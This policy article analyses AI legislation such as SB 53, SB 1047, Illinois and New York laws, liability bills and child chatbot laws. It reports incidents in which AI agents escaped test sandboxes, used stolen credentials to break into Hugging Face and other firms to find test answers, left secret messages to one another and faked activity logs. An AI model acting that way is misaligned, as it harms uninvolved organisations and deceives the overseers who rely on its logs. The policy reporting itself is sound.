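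OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework requires those safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

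The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on a benchmark of autonomous work, and that the company should have fixed unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not think the wording was ambiguous.

Disclosure worked to the extent that OpenAI published its interpretation along with the model, so critics could challenge it within days. But a company that can decide what its own promise means on release day is not tightly bound by it. Outsiders also can't check the tests behind OpenAI's claim about autonomy. An independent auditor could have checked them, but Wiener removed the audits.

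The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December no finding or penalty under SB 53 had become public, in this case or any other. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Models that broke into other systems

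In the summer OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

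Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own. It announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the August hearing.

That announcement led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, told the hearing that the models had not escaped. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the model had been told it had no access. The organizations had names similar to those of the fictional targets.

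Jonathan Snow, who runs homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the companies had made the disclosures voluntarily. They did not come from SB 53's reporting system. The table includes two more OpenAI incidents.

| Incident | Was a report due under SB 53? | Did the developer make one? | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state, but open to argument | None known | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI later admitted its part |
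| OpenAI model leaves its sandbox and posts on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Probably not, since nobody reported an injury | Not known | OpenAI announced it in July |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Probably not, for the same reason | Not known | Reuters reported it in September |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | No, according to the state | None known | Anthropic announced it |
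| Meta's AI enters an outside company's systems | No, according to the state | None known | Meta announced it |

The German case is the most worrying for anyone who would rely on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI had not disclosed it before Reuters reported it, according to Pho's (2026) article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

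### Whether OpenAI should have reported

Snow said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". That is clearly right for the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm. The fourth requires only that a model materially increase catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

OpenAI's agents arguably did this. Mission Local, citing a review by METR, reported that they left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reads the exclusion too broadly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and nothing suggests that it was trying to provoke agents into deceiving their developer. The exclusion better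 fits an April experiment that KQED also described, in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape its test system and it did.

It is harder to say whether the agents' behavior showed a materially higher risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and people could reasonably disagree. If it did, OpenAI's report was due by August 5 at the latest, 15 days after the company announced its role. Snow gave the state's answer on August 10, before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their review in late August. The emergency office does not appear to have said publicly which part of the definition was not met, or whether it reconsidered after the review came out.

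Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It probably fits one of the bill's categories, a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and the bill did not require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on a software platform did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill also set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, so the state might have heard about the problem before Hugging Face did.

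### What the state knows

Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the reporting portal had received anything. He answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but did not give a number. The office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A total of zero would not show whether there were no reportable incidents or companies failed to report them.

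Snow said the office "can receive" large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but did not say whether it had received any. These summaries could have been the state's best chance of a warning, because OpenAI's trouble began inside its own network. Only officials with a specific need to know can see them, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI mentioned what it saw in May.

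Snow also told legislators that his office had briefed developers on their SB 53 duties after the incidents, more than six months after those duties began. He said the office was still writing its own procedures for responding to reports.

The office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since Newsom's expert panel had warned that trivial reports can overwhelm a reporting system. But Snow himself described these as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved businesses' live systems on their own. The legislature wanted reports so that officials would be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", according to the findings in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The reporting rule did not achieve that purpose in its first serious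 test.

Even people close to the law accept that it needs strengthening. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, calls the law a "critical first step" meant to generate evidence for later policy. It adds that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's panel and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. They have good reason to defend the law, so their admission carries some weight. Newsom's administration also recommended wider incident reporting in November, citing "dozens of recent incidents" (Governor of California).

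### Officials turned to other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Politico's reporting, relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53. He also has a binding agreement from 2025, when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring, that includes security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. That agreement may be more useful to him than SB 53.

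Fifteen other states, mostly Republican-led, wrote to OpenAI about the same attack. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states based their concerns on consumer protection, data privacy, and other laws. None of the 15 has a frontier AI law. The states asked for much of what SB 1047 would have provided, but a company can contest a demand letter more easily than a statute.

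Bonta was already preparing for more AI cases in February, when he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). His main case then was about nonconsensual sexual images made by xAI's chatbot, not catastrophic risk.

### No known whistleblower

No use of SB 53's whistleblower protection had become public by early December. That proves little, because the reporting channels are confidential and a successful report might never make the news. AI workers have been willing to speak out. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter this year calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety in September.

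SB 53 gives many workers little reason to use its reporting channel. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press compared it with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads, which protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. SB 53's special protection covers only safety staff. Those employees can report a danger before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's claim that the law offers no protection until then. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said a worker would need "a crystal ball" to judge that.

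Sunny Gandhi of Encode said the narrow definition was a compromise. AI companies feared that workers might expose trade secrets or use the protection unfairly, and Encode took those fears seriously. As a result, an engineer outside the safety team who noticed OpenAI's agents misbehaving in May would have been protected only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law, such as SB 53's requirement that it follow its own framework. The law also doesn't address companies' threats to take back departing workers' shares, which a former OpenAI researcher had described to the US Senate in 2024.

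### Changes in how companies behave

Both companies at the August hearing said they had changed how they test. OpenAI stopped the evaluations involved and redesigned its test environment. Anthropic temporarily limited itself to evaluations without open internet access and was adding monitoring. Neither credited SB 53, and embarrassment over the incidents would be enough to explain the changes.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack is evidence against the law's effectiveness. Snow said the company had seen similar misbehavior from its agents in the preceding weeks and had not fixed it in time. OpenAI's framework had to address this risk, and SB 53 required the company to follow it. Bonta could investigate whether it did so between May and July. METR and Redwood couldn't determine this because OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to look at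 how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

After another company published an account of a failure, Anthropic searched its logs and found three failures that it had missed. This is the best evidence this year that incident reporting can improve safety. But reports under SB 53 go to the state confidentially, so one would have had the same effect only if officials had passed on the warning.

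Some companies have changed their positions on regulation. OpenAI's leaders, for example, opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened. Guru suggested that legislators revisit SB 53's computing threshold, because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. Lowering the threshold would cover more models, but none of the summer's break-ins would have been reportable unless legislators also changed the definition of an incident.

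### Laws too new to judge

New York's amended RAISE Act and Colorado's new act take effect on January 1, 2027, although the court order in xAI's lawsuit may delay enforcement of the Colorado act. The first Illinois audits are due after January 1, 2028.

The effect of part of New York's law is predictable because its legislators copied California's list of reportable incidents. If another company's AI agents broke into a business in January 2027 and nobody was hurt, New York's shorter deadline would probably make no difference, because the developer would have nothing to report. Illinois uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and New York's deadline, so it may well have the same gap. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could close the gap there without waiting for the legislature.

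## Why do disclosure rules survive more often than liability?

California, New York and Illinois all require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but none of their frontier laws gives people injured by a model a new right to sue. Even SB 1047 would have left most lawsuits to the attorney general. Legislators have proposed many liability rules, but most have stalled in committee, been vetoed or been withdrawn. The clearest exceptions are rules that protect children who use chatbots.

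### Liability's record

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let judges order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it that October.

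The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone denied a loan by biased software. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped that person.

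The most complete attempt at AI liability in the US Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable if their failure to take reasonable care caused harm. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, which questioned the fairness of applying the bill to harm from before it passed. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. In April 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*.

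The break-ins of summer 2026 prompted more proposals. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under Hawley's plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. At a hearing on September 30, most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee stressed competition with China instead (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

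A week later Lori Trahan, who had co-written the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Because Trahan put liability in a separate bill from the federal rules on audits and incident reports, either could pass without the other.

The Senate negotiators who wanted a duty of care debated using a different enforcer, the commerce secretary, who could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would help prevent harm but would not compensate anybody.

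### A shield in return for reports

One state bill, Illinois SB 3444, would have reduced liability by protecting frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. The protection would have applied only if the developer published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

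The bill would therefore have excused ordinary carelessness, the basis of most negligence cases. A careless developer that had published its reports could have owed full compensation for a $900 million disaster but nothing for a $1.1 billion one. Weil and Arnold had warned California's panel about this trade of immunity for modest transparency.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reported. In May, Hoodline (2026) described a contest between the bill's liability shield and a rival plan for incident reports and outside audits. Illinois legislators chose the second approach later that month when they passed SB 315, which OpenAI also endorsed. SB 3444 does not seem to have gone beyond committee.

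The table adds three California measures from 2025 that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, summarized for EPIC.

| Measure | Effect on liability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in lawsuits over AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability extended to software | Adopted in 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal lawsuits over harm from AI | In committee in April 2026 |
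| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft of October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield for developers that publish reports | Apparently stopped in committee |
| California SB 771 | Fines of up to $1 million for social media platforms whose algorithms promote content that violates civil rights laws | Vetoed in 2025 |
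| California AB 316 | Defendants can't argue that an AI system caused the harm on its own | Signed in 2025 |
| California SB 243 | People injured by violations of chatbot rules can sue | Signed in 2025 |

AB 316 only removed one defense from cases that people could already bring, and it created no new right to sue. SB 243 went further, but only for companion chatbots, and California returned to that subject a year later.

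### The exception for children

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose to users that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Tech Policy Press reported that after legislators weakened the bill, Common Sense Media and other child safety groups withdrew their support and backed a stricter one, AB 1064.

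AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Families could have sued, and according to Newsday, the attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation.

In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he said could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His concern was reasonable, because a general-purpose chatbot can say almost anything, and a cautious company might well have shut minors out. But he does not seem to have objected to lawsuits as such, since SB 243 lets injured people recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

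Common Sense Media, AB 1064's sponsor, then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure. The measure, submitted on October 22, drew heavily on the vetoed bill and added independent audits, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It also included a right to sue. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in backing a ballot measure. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to OpenAI's role in writing it. One group, Children Now, found "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. The partners halted the campaign, but legislators used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

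Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assembly Member Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119 and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Operators that allow children must assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, maintain a crisis protocol, set protective defaults and hire independent auditors. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent harmful outputs, including sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, an operator that identifies minors and keeps them out avoids nearly all of these duties. The definition probably covers some general-purpose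 chatbots as well as products sold as companions.

Legislators replaced AB 1064's ban with a duty of care. Wiener made a similar change to SB 1047 in August 2024, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but Newsom still vetoed the bill.

SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. The July version seems to have allowed lawsuits over any violation. The final list leaves out risk assessments and audits, so public officials will have to enforce those, while families can sue over the failures most likely to hurt a child directly.

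The chatbot law gives victims a much stronger position than SB 53 does. Parents can sue under it if a chatbot operator ignores its crisis protocol and their child is hurt. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty when a frontier developer ignores its safety framework, and anyone hurt as a result has to bring an ordinary negligence case. WilmerHale found that the other AI and privacy bills of California's 2026 session left enforcement to public officials. One of them, SB 690, removed an existing right to sue under part of an older privacy law.

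### Cost, and what companies already do

Liability can cost a company far more than disclosure, and nobody can predict the amount. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that SB 53's maximum fine would be $20,000 per victim for a catastrophe with 50 victims. A court that found the developer negligent could order it to pay for all of the damage.

SB 1119 also exposes companies to damages, so cost alone doesn't explain why it became law. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in July unless legislators amended it, and another group complained about the burden on startups. But OpenAI supported it, even though the company could face lawsuits under it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). One likely difference is predictability. A chatbot operator can show a court that it took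 a list of required steps, such as turning off notifications and referring children to a crisis line, while a developer with a duty to take reasonable care against a biological attack has no such list.

Companies also accept rules more easily when they already do what the rules require. That helped SB 53, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted, and it also helps explain the chatbot law. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced that parents could link to a teenager's account, turn off features such as memory, and get alerts when the system detected acute distress. By the time SB 1119 passed, the company had reason to prefer a law that required its competitors to do the same.

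What companies already did explains the successful bills better than cost does. It explains the safety frameworks, much of the chatbot law and developers' support for the Illinois audits. It doesn't explain why Colorado's notices survived, since many employers there had never given them, but those notices were much cheaper than the duty to look for discrimination.

### Lobbying and governors' fears

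The industry spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, which ran the advertisement against Bores in New York, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta started its own super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, for California elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums were for elections across many states, so we can infer from them how much influence the companies wanted, but not what effect the money had on any particular bill.

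Lobbying explains why bills shrink better than it explains why disclosure outlasts liability. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047. The campaign against SB 53 the next year was milder. According to Transformer, companies stopped warning that liability would stifle small firms and instead complained about paperwork and trade secrets. That suggests companies will object to almost any new rule but fight hardest against liability.

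Nobody has shown who made the cuts to SB 53. Wiener's spokesman said they came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who was involved in particular edits, the office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

Governors worried about losing business. In California, the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, reported that the AI industry could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030. This fear helps explain the vetoes and the pressure for weaker bills. But it is a poor reason to prefer disclosure to liability, because customers in California could still sue a company that had left the state.

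### Evidence, courts and free speech

Newsom said SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and his panel recommended collecting information first. That is a reasonable argument against writing detailed technical standards for rare disasters, but a weak one against liability because, as Weil and Arnold told the panel, courts rule after the facts are known.

Liability probably survived for chatbots mainly because legislators had evidence of specific harms. Those who wrote SB 1119 could point to identifiable victims, grieving parents and transcripts of conversations. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff listed eight cases in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm or violence involving teenagers or young adults. They also cited a letter from 42 state attorneys general describing what parents had reported. The drafters could therefore say exactly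 which outputs a company had to prevent. Nobody had a comparable list for frontier models in 2024, and the first federal bill on liability for hacking by AI agents came only after agents had broken into real companies.

Another argument for leaving liability out is that courts can already deal with the harm. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that state laws on civil wrongs and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could apply to AI. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he also asked Congress for strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently thought existing law was insufficient.

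OpenAI's support for a shield against existing liability clearly shows that companies worry about it. But liability develops slowly. In a Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge let a product liability claim against Character.AI proceed, but the parties settled before a verdict. Disclosure laws may make such cases easier to win. Transformer pointed out that judges and juries could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care. If so, a company that accepts disclosure as the less burdensome alternative may also be helping future plaintiffs.

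Disclosure rules are at least as vulnerable to free-speech challenges as liability rules, so free-speech law does not explain why they survive more often. A rule that makes a company publish something is compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderated content such as hate speech. Safety frameworks are more factual than those reports, but AI companies are willing to make constitutional arguments, as xAI did in its complaint against Colorado.

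Companies can also claim that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The Florida judge rejected that defense at an early stage. The committee's staff also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 case that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts with less human direction. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. SB 771, the bill on social media algorithms, raised free-speech concerns too, but Newsom vetoed it as "premature" and said legislators should first find out whether existing civil rights laws were enough.

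### Whether narrow laws lead to stronger ones

Supporters of narrow laws rely on the California panel's idea of "evidence-generating policy". Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, made this case to the San Francisco Public Press in 2025, saying "we don't really know what the harms are going to be".

California's chatbot laws are the best evidence that narrow laws can lead to broader ones. Eleven months after signing SB 243, Newsom signed SB 1119, which kept the earlier law's definition of a companion chatbot and replaced its short list of protections for minors with a much longer one. Frontier AI laws have expanded similarly, with the audit requirement that Wiener cut from SB 53 becoming law in Illinois within a year.

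The narrow laws provided wording that had already survived a governor's review, along with sponsors who knew the subject, but they didn't supply the knowledge of harm in either case. Operators don't have to send their first annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027, so the legislators who wrote SB 1119 learned about the harm from parents, lawsuits and journalists instead. SB 53's reporting system also failed to bring in reports of the summer's break-ins.

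Critics of the narrow approach say that a weak law uses up political will and becomes the upper limit on regulation. The chatbot bills support this view. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he pointed to SB 243, a weaker bill he had signed, as the better way to protect children. Hochul similarly offered New York's sponsors California's text in place of their own.

Companies have also tried to use weaker commitments to limit state rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would go further by permanently overriding state laws.

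The evidence from California favors the supporters, with one qualification. SB 243 did not use up the political will for stronger rules, because the groups that wanted them refused to settle for it. They backed a rival bill, and after it was vetoed, Common Sense Media threatened to take the issue to voters. Ballot campaigns in California are expensive (Uber and Lyft spent more than $200 million to pass one measure about their drivers), so the threat probably gave companies and the governor a reason to negotiate. Supporters of liability for frontier models have had no comparable threat to make.

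A ceiling set by Congress would be much harder to raise, because a state could no longer go first. Congress could also create the liability that states have avoided. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump, who has urged Congress to hold back on regulating AI, could veto the bills.
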